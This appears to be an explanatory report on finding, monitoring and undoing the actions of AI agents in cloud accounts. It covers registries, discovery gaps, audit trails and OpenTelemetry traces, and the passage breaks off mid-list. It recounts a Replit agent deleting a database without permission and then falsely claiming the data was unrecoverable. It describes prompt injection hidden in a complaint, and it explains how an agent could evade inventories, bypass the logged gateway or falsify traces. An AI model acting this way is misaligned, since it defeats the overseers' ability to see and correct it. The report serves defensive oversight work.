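# Monitoring and rollback of AI agents in cloud environments: what discovery, logging and undo can and cannot guarantee

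## AI agents in cloud accounts and the tools that track and reverse their actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Many companies run agents in the cloud, on computers they rent from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. These agents change databases, settings and customer records. Since 2025, backup firms, security firms and cloud providers have released products that they say can find these agents, record what they do and reverse their mistakes.

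### What an agent consists of

A language model on its own produces only text. As *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes, the model lists the steps, and the user opens the calendar, creates the ticket and updates the customer record. The model cannot see what happened and has to guess.

An agent also carries out the work. Ordinary software around the model runs a loop in which it sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a request to an outside program, and the software passes the request on and adds the result to the record for the next round. Each request, such as a database query, a cloud command or an e-mail, is called a tool call. If a call fails, the error message usually goes back to the model too, and the model may try again with different inputs. The loop runs until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit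 on time or money. Some tool calls only look up information. Others change something outside the agent, and such a change is called a side effect.

Besides the model and the loop, an agent usually has a memory and a configuration. The memory is text that the software keeps from one step or task to the next. The configuration consists of the standing instructions, the choice of model and the list of tools. The agent also has an identity, which is the name other systems use for it. Credentials (a password, key or token) prove that identity, and permissions determine what the identity is allowed to do.

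An agent can break while the data around it stays intact. The backup firm Druva sells a service that restores agents after somebody deletes or alters them. It keeps copies of agents that customers have built in Microsoft Copilot Studio and restores a single one on request, according to Help Net Security's *Druva helps restore AI agents without rolling back entire environments* (2026). *AI Agents Are Everywhere. Do You Know What They’re Doing?* (2026), from the competing backup firm Commvault, says that repairing the agent may leave the business process broken, because the data that the agent changed may need recovery too.

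Permissions matter a lot for agents because nobody specifies beforehand which calls an agent will make. A script runs the steps its author wrote, but people give agents what Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, called "intentions and goals" in a speech (ITPro, *Trust and security top of mind*, 2026). Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that he would rather use a script for critical jobs such as updating a database (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*). A company that gives such a job to an agent cannot list the side effects in advance, only the actions that the agent's credentials would allow.

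### Accounts, regions and two kinds of request

A cloud account holds a customer's resources, users and bills with a provider. A resource is anything the customer rents, such as a virtual machine, a storage area or a database. Large companies tend to have many accounts, for instance one for testing and another for the live shop. Providers also group their data centres into geographic regions. AWS (2022) counts regions among its isolation boundaries, meaning that a failure in one region should not spread to another. A product may be available in only some regions. In December 2026 Continuum, an AWS security service that finds and corrects risks, was available only as a preview for approved customers in Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Ireland, according to El Español's *AWS se centra en el control de los agentes IA* (2026).

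AI agents, like other software, use the cloud through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are fixed sets of requests that a service accepts from other programs. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* divides these requests into control-plane and data-plane requests. Control-plane requests create, describe, change, list or delete resources, for example by launching a virtual machine or creating a storage bucket. Data-plane requests do a service's everyday work, such as putting a file into the bucket, fetching it again, or reading or writing an item in a database table. An agent can therefore destroy customer records either by deleting the whole database with one control-plane request or by emptying it with a series of data-plane requests, which leaves the database itself in place.

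Permissions are set through the control plane. AWS's *Appendix A* lists creating a role (an identity that a person or program can take on) and attaching a policy (a written set of permissions) to it as control-plane actions. An agent allowed to take these actions without further limits could grant itself more permissions.

### How agents reach their tools

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and gave to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to WorkOS's *Everything your team needs to know about MCP in 2026*. The MCP documentation defines the host as the application that contains the model, the client as a connector inside the host, and the server as the program that offers the tools. The client requests the server's list of tools and receives a name,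 a description and an input format for each. The model then picks a tool and fills in the inputs.

The example tool call in Model Context Protocol (2026), published with the protocol's July 2026 version, is only a few lines long. It contains the type of request (a tool call), the tool (search), the input (otters) and the name and version of the calling application. The maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software development kits, and managers at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft endorsed the new version. This version also removed sessions, in which the server kept track of a connection from one call to the next. If two calls belong together, such as opening a shopping basket and adding an item to it, the server now returns an identifier that the model must repeat in the next call.

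The Model Context Protocol (2025) documentation sets out an authorisation procedure for servers that clients reach over the web. A server on the same machine as the client instead takes its credentials from that machine's environment, so an agent that a developer starts on her own laptop may well act with her credentials and appear in other systems under her name.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states that a human "should" always be able to deny a tool call and that clients "should" log tool use for audit. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that a product may depart from for good reason, while "must" marks a requirement. A product can therefore comply with MCP without keeping a log or asking anyone before it acts. The specification does require servers to check their inputs and control access.

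### A complaints agent that gets everything wrong

Take a hypothetical online shop whose agent reads customers' complaints and has permission to settle them. One morning the agent handles a complaint in four steps:

1. It edits a customer record in the shop's database.
2. It orders a 200-dollar replacement from a supplier.
3. It e-mails the customer to announce the replacement and a refund.
4. It refunds 80 dollars.

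All four steps turn out to be wrong. The record was correct before the edit, and the shop owed the customer neither the goods nor the money that the e-mail promised. Some of the steps are easier to undo than others. The scenario is plausible, since companies already rely on agents for refunds, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026).

### Discovery, observability and undo

The shop has to know that the agent exists before it can do anything about what the agent did that morning. A discovery tool searches accounts and platforms for agents and builds an inventory of those an organisation runs, with their owners, permissions and tools.

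Observability depends on a record of what an agent does, which can be made at either end of a tool call. The agent's software can keep a trace of each task, listing prompts, model outputs and tool calls in order. The cloud provider or application that receives the requests can keep an audit log of them, independently of the agent. IBM's *Advancing AI operations with AI Agent and LLM Observability* (2026) advertises a trace view in which staff follow a task through its model calls and tool calls to the outcome. Neither record shows by itself that something went wrong. The complaints agent's four requests, for example, were all valid and all succeeded. An agent can also complete a request without an error and still retrieve the wrong information, as Snowflake acknowledges in announcing a product similar to IBM's.

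Undo, which vendors mostly call rollback or rewind, means returning data or settings to an earlier state, or taking a new action that offsets the old one. *Rubrik Hits 'Undo' on AI Agent Mistakes*, in Virtualization & Cloud Review, reports that a representative of the backup firm Rubrik, presenting its Agent Rewind, compared monitoring without undo to a security camera that records a break-in but cannot help restore what was stolen.

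Most companies that sell tools for tracking and reversing agents' actions started in an older, related business. Cloud providers already run the accounts. AWS now offers IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with credentials, as ITPro reported. It also offers a Continuum feature that finds agents running inside an organisation, and AWS Agent Registry, which AiSeek's *AWS Agent Registry launches in GovCloud US‑West* (2026) describes as a central catalogue. Identity firms, which manage employees' logins and permissions, are extending that service to agents. Their market is growing. In a 2026 survey by the security training organisation SANS, cited by ITPro, 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in identities that belong to software rather than people. Security firms look for excessive access and for attacks. Backup firms already hold copies of their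 customers' data, and Rubrik, Commvault, Druva and Cohesity (with its Agent Resilience) have built their agent products on that.

The backup and security industries are converging. Veeam, another backup firm, sells Agent Commander, which combines its recovery technology with Securiti AI's data-security platform, according to Campus Technology's *Veeam Launches Agent Commander to Help Detect Enterprise AI Risk* (2026). Before the private preview, TechTarget reported Veeam's promise that the product would detect risks, protect AI systems and undo agents' actions. Commvault has partnered with the security firm Zscaler, according to Kovar's *Commvault Unveils Recovery Studio, Expands AgentRecover For AI Recovery* (2026). Much of this technology is still in preview or early access, so there is little independent experience to compare with the vendors' claims.

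### Honest faults, hostile input and unauthorised aims

The complaints agent could have arrived at its four wrong steps for quite different reasons.

An agent may make an honest mistake while trying to do what a shop wants, perhaps by confusing two customers with the same name. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, without his permission. The agent then told him, falsely, that nobody could restore the data. Saved versions of the code later made it possible to reverse the mistake. A Replit spokesman told IT Brew that the false statement was a hallucination. Nothing in that explanation suggests that the agent had an aim of its own, so the case counts as an honest mistake even though the agent exceeded its permission.

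Somebody may also have misled the agent. Suppose the complaint contained instructions in white type to change the delivery address, send a new machine and pay 80 dollars. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the MCP maintainers on risk labels for tools, explains that language models follow instructions in the text they read and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. The post cites researchers who demonstrated an attack that combined a malicious description in a Google Calendar entry with a calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's machine. The programmer Simon Willison calls the conditions for this kind of data theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out. The complaints agent meets all three in its ordinary work, because it has access to the customer database,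 reads incoming complaints and can send e-mail.

An agent may also pursue something its operator did not authorise without anyone deceiving it. For example, if the shop asked it to reduce the number of open complaints, it might start settling them with refunds that it knew the rules forbade. ITPro wrote of repeated incidents with "rogue agents" in 2026, but the term is used loosely. Virtualization & Cloud Review also wrote of agents that "go rogue" when introducing a product meant to deal with ordinary mistakes. In practice, it is also hard to tell this behaviour from an honest mistake, because an agent that misreads the refund rules may send exactly the same request to the payment service as one that disregards them.

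The cause still affects what a tool can guarantee. An agent that makes an honest mistake has no reason to tamper with the record of it. An attacker can choose the actions that are hardest to reverse. An agent with an aim of its own may have reason to stay out of the inventory, falsify its trace or delete the backups, if its permissions allow it.

### What "guarantee" means

In this report, a guarantee is a result that holds whenever stated conditions hold. For example, if the shop's payment service checks every refund against a limit of 100 dollars, and the agent has no other way to reach the money or change the limit, then no single refund can exceed 100 dollars, whatever the model outputs and even if someone has misled it. This guarantee covers only the size of each refund, so it would not have stopped the mistaken 80-dollar refund or a hundred more like it.

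Many safeguards in this field provide information but no guarantee. Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or able to interact with the outside world, and a client may use the labels to decide when to ask a human for confirmation. If the labels are missing, the client should assume the worst on each point. But a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The protocol's maintainers therefore call the labels hints rather than contracts, and recommend network controls or sandboxing (running a program in a closed-off environment) to anyone who needs a guarantee against data theft. AWS aims for something firmer with Greenlight, a service in preview that, according to ETV Bharat, turns plain-language instructions into rules it can check separately from the model. This check doesn't depend on the model behaving well,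 but the rule still has to express what the author of the instruction meant.

Vendors sometimes state the conditions on recovery, but seldom in the headline. According to SiliconANGLE's *Commvault rolls out AI capabilities to secure agentic workflows and data* (2026), Commvault announced "one-click" recovery in April 2026 that would return data, systems and configurations to known good states after trouble with an agent. By November the firm had renamed the product AgentRecover and was planning early access on two agent platforms, Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. In its FAQ, Commvault now cautioned that recovery to a trusted point "does not imply selective reversal of only the agent’s changes". The two statements are consistent because a known good state is not the same as the present state with only the agent's mistakes removed, but a customer who had read only the April announcement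 could easily have expected the latter.

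## How an inventory of agents is built and which agents it misses

No single source can list every agent the online shop runs. Companies therefore combine several searches, each of which relies on a trace that some agents leave, such as a form a developer filled in, a resource in a cloud account, a login or a program on a laptop. The list misses any agent that leaves none of the traces the company looks for.

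The searches also differ in what they count as one agent. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security program for employees' computers, counts each combination of user, device and type of agent once. If one person runs the coding agent Claude Code in 15 project folders on one computer, Defender counts one agent. Prisma AIRS, a security product, counts every saved version of an agent on Amazon Bedrock (AWS's platform for building AI applications) as a separate item, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Agent Discovery*. Two tools can therefore report different totals for the same company even if neither has missed an agent.

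### Registration by hand

In the simplest method, people enter their agents in a catalogue. In AWS's Agent Registry, for example, an administrator creates the registry and sets the rules for approval. A developer then submits a record describing an agent, a tool or an MCP server, and a curator approves or rejects it. Colleagues can search for approved records. Instead of typing the details, the developer can supply a web address from which the registry copies the list of tools or the agent's published description, as AWS's *Synchronize records from external sources* explains.

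A catalogue record can state who built an agent and what it is for, which a scan would struggle to establish. The catalogue can also cover agents in other clouds and in the company's own data centre, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS previews a cloud-agnostic registry for managing agentic fleets at scale* (2026). But it misses every agent that nobody enters, and a developer who automates one tedious job in an afternoon may well not think to register the result. It can also list agents that no longer exist, since an agent can be gone for months before a curator marks its record as out of date.

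A company or provider can close part of this gap by making unregistered agents fail. When Microsoft replaced the programming interface for its registry, its *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) warned that agents would stop working unless customers registered them again by 15 June. Such a deadline affects only agents on a platform that checks for registration, so an agent that a developer runs elsewhere keeps working.

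### Listing agents through the cloud provider

A discovery tool can also query the cloud provider's control plane. It logs in to an account, lists all resources of a certain type, and fetches the configuration of each, then repeats this in every region and account. The resulting list doesn't depend on developers' memory or goodwill, but it includes only the resource types the tool requests, in the accounts and regions it has permission to read.

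AWS was still planning such automatic registration when it previewed its registry in April 2026, but had added it by the full release in five regions on 31 August (AWS, 2026). The feature covers two types of resource on AgentCore, the company's platform for running agents: runtimes, which host agents and MCP servers, and gateways, which present existing software to agents as tools. AWS says it finds both existing and new resources, though the first search can take up to 20 minutes. An agent on an ordinary virtual machine is neither a runtime nor a gateway, so somebody has to register it by hand.

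Automatic detection works only in accounts that belong to the same AWS organisation, which is a group of accounts under common management. It also works one region at a time, so a company with a registry in Ireland will not see its agents in Oregon until it creates a second registry there. Someone must switch the feature on, and the organisation's management account must authorise it. If an administrator withdraws that authorisation and later restores it, detection stays off until somebody switches it on again, and the list would go stale in the meantime.

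AWS may list something that is not an agent. Its software cannot distinguish an MCP server from an agent that other programs reach through MCP, so it lists every runtime as an agent and leaves people to correct any wrong entries. It also removes the record when somebody deletes the runtime or the account leaves the organisation. The current list therefore cannot show which agents existed last Tuesday, when a customer record changed. To find out, the shop needs older copies of the list or an audit log.

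Google's registry has a wider reach, but some of its automatic registration depends on the developer. Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents* says that agents on Google's Agent Runtime are registered automatically on deployment, as are built-in agents such as those in Google Workspace. On Google Kubernetes Engine and Cloud Run, two general services for running software, the developer must mark a program as an agent with a label or a deployment option, or Google treats it as ordinary software. Google Cloud says that agents in other clouds or in a company's own data centre must be registered manually.

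By default, Google's search covers one project, Google's unit for grouping resources and permissions. An administrator can define a "management boundary" that includes several projects, but an agent registered by hand in one member project is still visible only in that project. To make it visible across the boundary, someone has to register it in the central management project.

Microsoft aims for the broadest coverage. Its product for managing agents, Agent 365, went on general sale on 1 May 2026, and Microsoft calls the product's registry a complete inventory of an organisation's agents. Microsoft says the registry lists agents from Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents with little or no code, as soon as they are created. It also says that in June 2026 Copilot Studio was the only platform whose draft agents administrators could see.

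To list agents from outside Microsoft's own platforms, an administrator connects the registry to the other provider. In June this feature was in preview and supported only Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. The administrator chooses a region, enters credentials and starts the import manually. Microsoft planned to add scheduled imports in a later release. Without them, a new agent on Bedrock could stay off the list until someone ran an import.

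Microsoft's instructions for connecting to Bedrock call for a key that can run and delete agents as well as list and read them, so anyone who stole the key could do the same. The instructions name no permission for AgentCore, which uses a separate set. As documented in June, a key with only the listed permissions could not find the runtimes that AWS's own registry detects. An administrator who sees a working connection to AWS could easily assume that those runtimes are included.

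### Products that search several clouds

Security and management firms sell tools that combine such lists from several providers. Each tool covers only the sources it is connected to. ServiceNow's *Enterprise AI discovery* names AWS Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure AI services and Copilot Studio, Google's Vertex AI and ServiceNow's own platform among the sources for its AI Control Tower. Techzine reported Salesforce's promise that the scanners in its MuleSoft Agent Fabric will leave "no visibility gaps". At best, this holds for the platforms a customer has linked, since the same article says that the scanners search those platforms and that the customer registers home-made agents by supplying their web addresses.

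Prisma AIRS has narrower limits, according to its maker's documentation. It covers agents on AWS Bedrock, and Azure AI Foundry agents and OpenAI assistants on Microsoft Azure. On Azure it reads only how agents are set up, not their live activity, and it leaves out an older type of project that Microsoft calls hub-based. The customer must first connect each cloud account, and an administrator must update the permissions of any account connected before agent discovery existed. These limits may have loosened since they were documented, but Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2025), a release note that the firm updated in May 2026, still listed the same platforms.

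SAP LeanIX, a catalogue of a company's software, has an older connection to Google that covers agents in a single project and collects little information about them. SAP LeanIX's *Get a complete inventory of your Google Cloud AI assets* announces a replacement that draws on Google's Agent Registry and finds agents and MCP servers across projects. Customers who don't switch keep the old connection and its limits. The new connection misses any agent that Google's registry misses, such as one on Google Kubernetes Engine whose developer left out the label.

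### Identities and permission grants

An agent needs credentials to do anything in a company's systems, so a security team can also find agents through the identity system. The team exports the list of software identities, along with the permissions that employees have granted to outside applications, and looks for entries that agents use. Because each entry is tied to permissions, this search tends to find the agents that can do damage.

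An inventory works best if agents have a special type of identity. Microsoft offers one called Entra Agent ID, named after Entra, its system for managing logins and access. The Entra administration page shows only agents that have such an identity, while Agent 365 also lists agents without one, according to Microsoft. Conversely, some existing blueprints, the templates from which Microsoft's agent identities are made, do not appear in Agent 365 until somebody registers them. On Google's Cloud Run, a program marked as an agent must use an agent identity or its deployment fails.

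None of this helps find an agent that uses an ordinary identity. If the complaints agent logs in with the account that the shop's billing software has used for years, no new entry appears in the identity list. An agent that uses an employee's login looks like the employee. Sharing credentials also makes it harder to attribute a logged action to an agent.

### Network traffic and model logs

Most agents must contact a language model repeatedly, and those contacts leave records. A company can compare the destinations of its outgoing network connections with a list of known model services and trace each match to a computer or user. Microsoft (2026) says the network controls in Agent 365 can help identify unsanctioned use of AI. These controls cover agents from Copilot Studio and agents on employees' devices.

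A connection shows that something on a machine used a model, but not whether an agent acted on the answer or a person asked for help with a letter. The search also misses machines whose traffic doesn't pass through the company's network controls, and models that run on the same machine as the agent.

Logs kept by the model service can contain more. Prisma AIRS uses Bedrock's logs to work out which agents contact which models, tools and other agents. If a log includes the full text of requests, a security team may find tool descriptions in it, which are a good sign that the caller is an agent. But a company gets such logs only for services it has an account with, so a developer who pays for a different model with a personal card doesn't show up in them.

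### Code repositories

A scan of source code can find an agent before it runs. The scanner searches the company's code repositories for software packages developers use to build agents, calls to models and standing instructions written into the code. It can also search the automated pipelines that test and release software. Elkaim and Zatz (2026), in *Discover Every AI Agent Your Organization Builds, Across Every Major Cloud Platform*, claim that their firm, Lasso, scans both repositories and pipelines. Lasso lists each agent's parts, including its model, instructions, tools and the software it depends on.

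The number of agents a code scan finds may be quite different from the number running, because one program can run in 20 accounts or in none. The scan also misses code that never leaves a developer's laptop and many agents that business staff build on web platforms without writing code. Lasso connects to those platforms separately.

### Employees' machines

Some agents run on their users' computers, and a cloud account may show only the user's login. Security software on the machine looks for these agents by checking for known programs and their settings. Defender's preview does this for a fixed list of products, which in June 2026 included Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenClaw. It also finds some of the MCP servers that those agents are set up to use. The search covered only Windows machines that the company had enrolled in Defender. It missed agents on Macs and agents that developers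 had written themselves.

### Agents that slip past several searches

A script is probably the hardest kind of agent to inventory. Suppose a developer at the shop writes one that runs every night on an existing virtual machine. It sends new complaints to a model, using the shop's general service credential, and carries out whatever tool calls the model returns. The script is an agent, but the provider's list shows an ordinary virtual machine, and the identity system shows a credential that other programs also use. The model log shows calls that may look much like those of a harmless program that uses the same credential to summarise complaints. A code scan could find the script, but only if the developer saved it in a repository that the scanner can read.

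Agents inside purchased software are also hard to see, because the seller runs them in its own accounts, which the customer cannot search. Microsoft names Zendesk and Egnyte among the firms whose agents work with Agent 365, but for other products the customer may see only that the software has access to the customer's data. The customer may have granted that access years before the seller added an agent, so the identity records might not change when an employee switches the agent on.

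An agent may also start other agents to do parts of a task and shut them down minutes later. A daily search will usually miss these sub-agents. Even a continuous search will miss them if they run inside the same program as their parent, because the provider then sees a single resource. This matters less to the shop if the sub-agents can do no more than the parent, which is already on the list. If they have their own credentials, the list leaves out part of what the complaints agent can do.

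Whole accounts can also be missing from the inventory. A team may have opened an account for a trial, or the company may have acquired one along with another firm. No product searches an account that nobody has connected, and its absence doesn't show up as an error.

Most of these agents are unlisted by accident, but an attacker with permission to deploy software could use the same gaps to hide one, by leaving out Google's label or using a shared credential.

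A company can limit the damage by controlling access to the systems it cares about most. Suppose the shop's payment service accepts refund requests only from identities in the inventory, and each identity belongs to one agent whose credentials no other program can obtain. Then every agent that can pay refunds directly is in the inventory, even if the shop doesn't know how many scripts run elsewhere. An unlisted agent could still get a listed one to pay a refund on its behalf. The guarantee also covers only refunds, so the customer database would need its own check.

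### What a listed agent is allowed to do

An inventory may list an agent without showing what it can change. The record that AWS creates for a detected runtime contains an address, a protocol and, if there is one, a reference to the agent's identity, but not the permissions attached to that identity. Google's automatic registration cannot capture even the identity or address of agents that don't use Agent2Agent, an open protocol through which agents describe themselves and communicate. According to Techzine, MuleSoft's scanners collect data permissions "where available".

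To work out what the complaints agent may do, the shop would have to look up the agent's identity, the roles that identity can take on, and the policies attached to each role. It would also have to check the customer database, which may have its own access rules, and each tool, which may use separate credentials. For example, if the agent sends a refund request to an MCP server that logs in to the payment service with its own key, the limit on refunds depends on that key. The agent's own permissions might include only the right to contact the server.

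Some agents act with the access of whoever is using them, so the same agent can read more for the finance director than for a trainee. The inventory would need to list such an agent's users as well as its permissions.

Descriptions of an agent's skills don't reliably show what it can access, because its developer writes them. An agent described only as answering complaints may still have a credential that can delete the database. Microsoft has announced a feature that should help by linking agents on employees' devices to their MCP servers, the identities they use and the cloud resources those identities can reach. It may not cover a key stored on somebody else's MCP server.

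### Surveys of unsanctioned agents

Two surveys from April 2026 suggest that unlisted agents are common, though both had sponsors with something to sell. The better-known one is *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It collected 418 online responses in January 2026 from IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, as the alliance disclosed in its press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

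The headline of that release states that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their environments, but the survey question seems to have been different. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), 82% had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT had not known about. Token Security (2026) describes agents or "autonomous" workflows created without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams. Neither account quotes the question. Whether it asked about "workflows" or "autonomous workflows" could change the figure quite a bit, because an ordinary automation that contains no language model might count as a workflow.

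The figure also concerns agents that the company has since found. A company that searches thoroughly is more likely to find one, so a "yes" may reflect a good search as much as poor control. The alliance sees a contradiction between the 82% and the 68% who reported high confidence in their view of their agents. If both figures cover all respondents, at least half gave both answers. Some of these were surely overconfident, but others may have felt confident because they had just found the agents they were missing.

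Respondents' answers about where they found the unexpected agents are more useful for planning a search. The most common places were internal automation and scripting environments (51%), followed by LLM platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%), and then workflows created by developers and purchased software with built-in automation (40% each). The providers' automatic lists are also least useful for finding agents in scripts and purchased software.

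The other survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), has 445 responses from September and November 2025. Zenity, another seller of agent security, financed it and helped write the questions. In the survey, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, which is a very wide range. Unsanctioned agents lack approval but are not necessarily unknown, and a respondent who can give a number presumably knows about at least some of them. Only 15% said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

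Neither release describes a random sample of companies. The surveys are decent evidence that security teams often come across agents they had not approved or known about, but a company cannot work out from them how many such agents it has yet to find.

### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

A company can roughly estimate how many agents it has by applying capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, to its own lists. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch more and see what share of the second catch is marked. For agents, two separate searches replace the two catches.

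Suppose a search through the cloud provider finds 120 agents, a search of identity records finds 90, and 60 agents are on both lists. Together the searches found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents. The identity search found 60 of the 120 agents on the provider's list, or half. If it also found half of all the agents in the company, its 90 agents are half of the total. The total is 120 × 90 / 60 = 180, so neither search found the remaining 30.

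The weak point is the assumption that the identity search is as good at finding the remaining agents as it is at finding those on the provider's list. This is doubtful. An agent on an official platform tends to have both a recognisable resource and an identity of its own, while a script often has neither. Take a company with 100 agents on official platforms and 200 scripts:

| Kind of agent | Actual number | Provider search | Identity search | On both lists |
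|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official platform | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Script | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 300 | 120 | 90 | 60 |

The bottom row has the same 120, 90 and 60 as before, so the formula again gives 180. But the company has 300 agents, and 150 of them are unseen instead of 30. The estimate is too low because both searches tend to find the same agents and miss the same others. Most agents on the provider's list are easy to find, so the identity search looks more complete than it is.

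The company can get a better estimate by calculating each kind separately. Official agents come to 80 × 70 / 56 = 100 and scripts to 40 × 20 / 4 = 200, which is correct. In practice the estimate for scripts would be unreliable, because it depends on an overlap of only four. With three scripts in common it would be about 267, and with five it would be 160.

No calculation can account for agents that neither search can ever find. If the company had another 100 agents in accounts that nobody had connected, both searches' counts and their overlap would stay the same. The estimate would still be 180, or 300 with the improved method, but the true total would be 400.

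The estimate can also be too high. AWS names detected agents by account, region and resource number, not by the name the developer chose, so a company may not recognise that an agent is on both lists. If it misses 15 of the 60 shared agents, the overlap shrinks to 45 and the estimated total rises to 240. Searches of different places, such as cloud accounts and laptops, have hardly any overlap, so the formula gives a huge number or none at all. The lists should also date from about the same time, because agents added or removed between the searches reduce the overlap.

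A good way to check the inventory is to choose some accounts and machines at random and have people inspect everything that runs on them. Scripts would have the same chance of inclusion as official agents, and the inspectors could count the ones that automatic searches had missed. The sample could still only include accounts and machines that the company knows it has.

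## What is recorded when an agent acts

Suppose the complaints agent is in the shop's inventory, and the shop wants to know what the agent did. In the first of its four steps, the agent changed a customer's delivery address from 12 Mill Lane to 21 Mill Lane. The shop keeps its customer records in DynamoDB, an AWS database service. The agent runs on a virtual machine and sends its tool calls to a gateway, a program between agents and tools that controls who may use which tools. The gateway forwards the call to the customer tool, a small program that edits the database.

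### One edit, five records

Software at five points along this route can record the edit. In simplified form, the records might look like this:

| Where | Record of the edit |
|---|---|
| Agent's trace | 09:14:02, agent "complaints", conversation 81, trace 5f3a, call 7 to update_customer, customer 4711, new address 21 Mill Lane |
| Gateway | 09:14:02, caller "complaints", trace 5f3a, request to update_customer |
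| Operating system of the agent's machine | 09:14:02, process 3120, child of process 3098, opens a connection to the gateway |
| Cloud audit log | 09:14:03, role "customer-tool", request Q902 to update an item, table Customers, customer 4711 |
| Database's change log | 09:14:03, customer 4711, address before: 12 Mill Lane, after: 21 Mill Lane |

Only the trace links the edit to the complaint the agent was working on. The old address appears only in the change log, because a request to change an address contains at most the new one. DynamoDB's change log, which AWS calls a stream, keeps its entries for 24 hours and normally doesn't identify who made a change. The audit log identifies only the customer tool, because the tool logs in to the database with its own role.

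The operating system's record may be the best of the five if the agent leaves the usual route, even though it looks like the least useful. Suppose the agent writes and runs a script that connects directly to the database. The trace might contain a single call to a tool named "run script", and the gateway would have no entry for the edit. The operating system would still record a new process and its connection to the database.

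To reconstruct what happened, staff need identifiers that appear in more than one record. The agent's software can create a trace number at the start of a task and send it with each request, so that the gateway and the customer tool can record it too. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, doesn't store the trace number, but it does store a separate number that AWS assigns to each request and returns to the caller. If the customer tool copies that number, Q902, into its part of the trace, the shop can follow the edit from the complaint to the database request.

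The change log contains neither number, so staff have to match its entries to requests by customer and time. This usually works, but if two programs edit the same customer's record within a second, it may be unclear which request produced which change. CloudTrail gives times in whole seconds, and AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* warns that events appear in its log files in no specific order. AWS Config, which records how resources are set up, has a similar problem. It may create only one entry when several users change the same resource in quick succession, and AWS acknowledges that its customers may then be unable to tell who changed what.

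### The agent's trace and OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for the records that software keeps of its own operation. A shared format makes it easier for a company to search traces from different makers' agents together. The basic unit of a trace is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Spans contain the identifier of the span that caused them, so together they form a tree, with the task at the top and the model calls and tool calls underneath.

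OpenTelemetry had long defined spans for web requests and database queries but had none for invoking an agent, as the database firm Greptime (2026) points out. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI now define spans for creating and invoking an agent, calling a model, retrieving documents and executing a tool, and name the fields in each. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists many fields, including ones for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation and the individual tool call.

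Few of these fields are compulsory. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the type of operation and, if the call failed, the type of error. It recommends including the tool's name and the call's identifier. The tool's inputs and result are "opt-in", meaning the software leaves them out unless somebody asks for them. A trace of the complaints agent on default settings would show that the agent called update_customer at 9:14 and that the call succeeded, but not which customer it edited or what it wrote.

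Under the conventions, software also should not capture the model's instructions, prompts and outputs by default, because they are often large and tend to contain sensitive information. A company can choose to record this text in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best for places such as test environments. For live systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference in the span. The shop could then let its engineers study timings and errors without giving them access to customers' complaints.

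Even with everything switched on, a trace contains only what the agent's software reports. Some libraries create spans automatically, but developers often write tools in their own programs, and the conventions encourage them to add spans by hand for calls the libraries miss. If a developer forgets to add one, the call leaves no span. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money, so the trace needed to investigate a particular complaint may be gone. Some fields are guesses, such as the provider's name. Several providers offer models through an interface that OpenAI designed, so the software may list OpenAI as the provider when another company ran the model. OpenTelemetry's conventions call only for the software's "best knowledge" in this field.

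The field names in the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions may still change. The conventions have the status "Development", and in June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), they had no official release there as of 21 August. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, software that followed version 1.36 or earlier should keep using the old names until a user opts in to the new ones. Two agents in the same company may therefore record the model provider under different field names, and a search for one name would miss the other agent's records. Support also varies by model. Greptime rates the library for OpenAI's models as the most mature and says that community libraries cover Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock.

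### Recording from the operating system

A company can avoid relying on the agent's software by recording what happens on the machine. AgentSight, an open-source program for Linux, does this with eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The paper *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that agent frameworks change constantly, while the ways any program starts processes, opens files and contacts the network change slowly. Recording at those points requires no cooperation from the agent's developer.

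AgentSight collects two streams. The first is the agent's conversation with the model. Agents encrypt this traffic, so AgentSight reads it by attaching to the functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL that handle the text before encryption and after decryption. The second is kernel events, such as a process starting, a file opening or a connection to another machine. A filter in the kernel discards events that don't come from the agent or its descendant processes.

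The program then has to work out which model output led to which event, and it uses three clues:

- The process tree shows whether the agent, or something that the agent started, caused the event.
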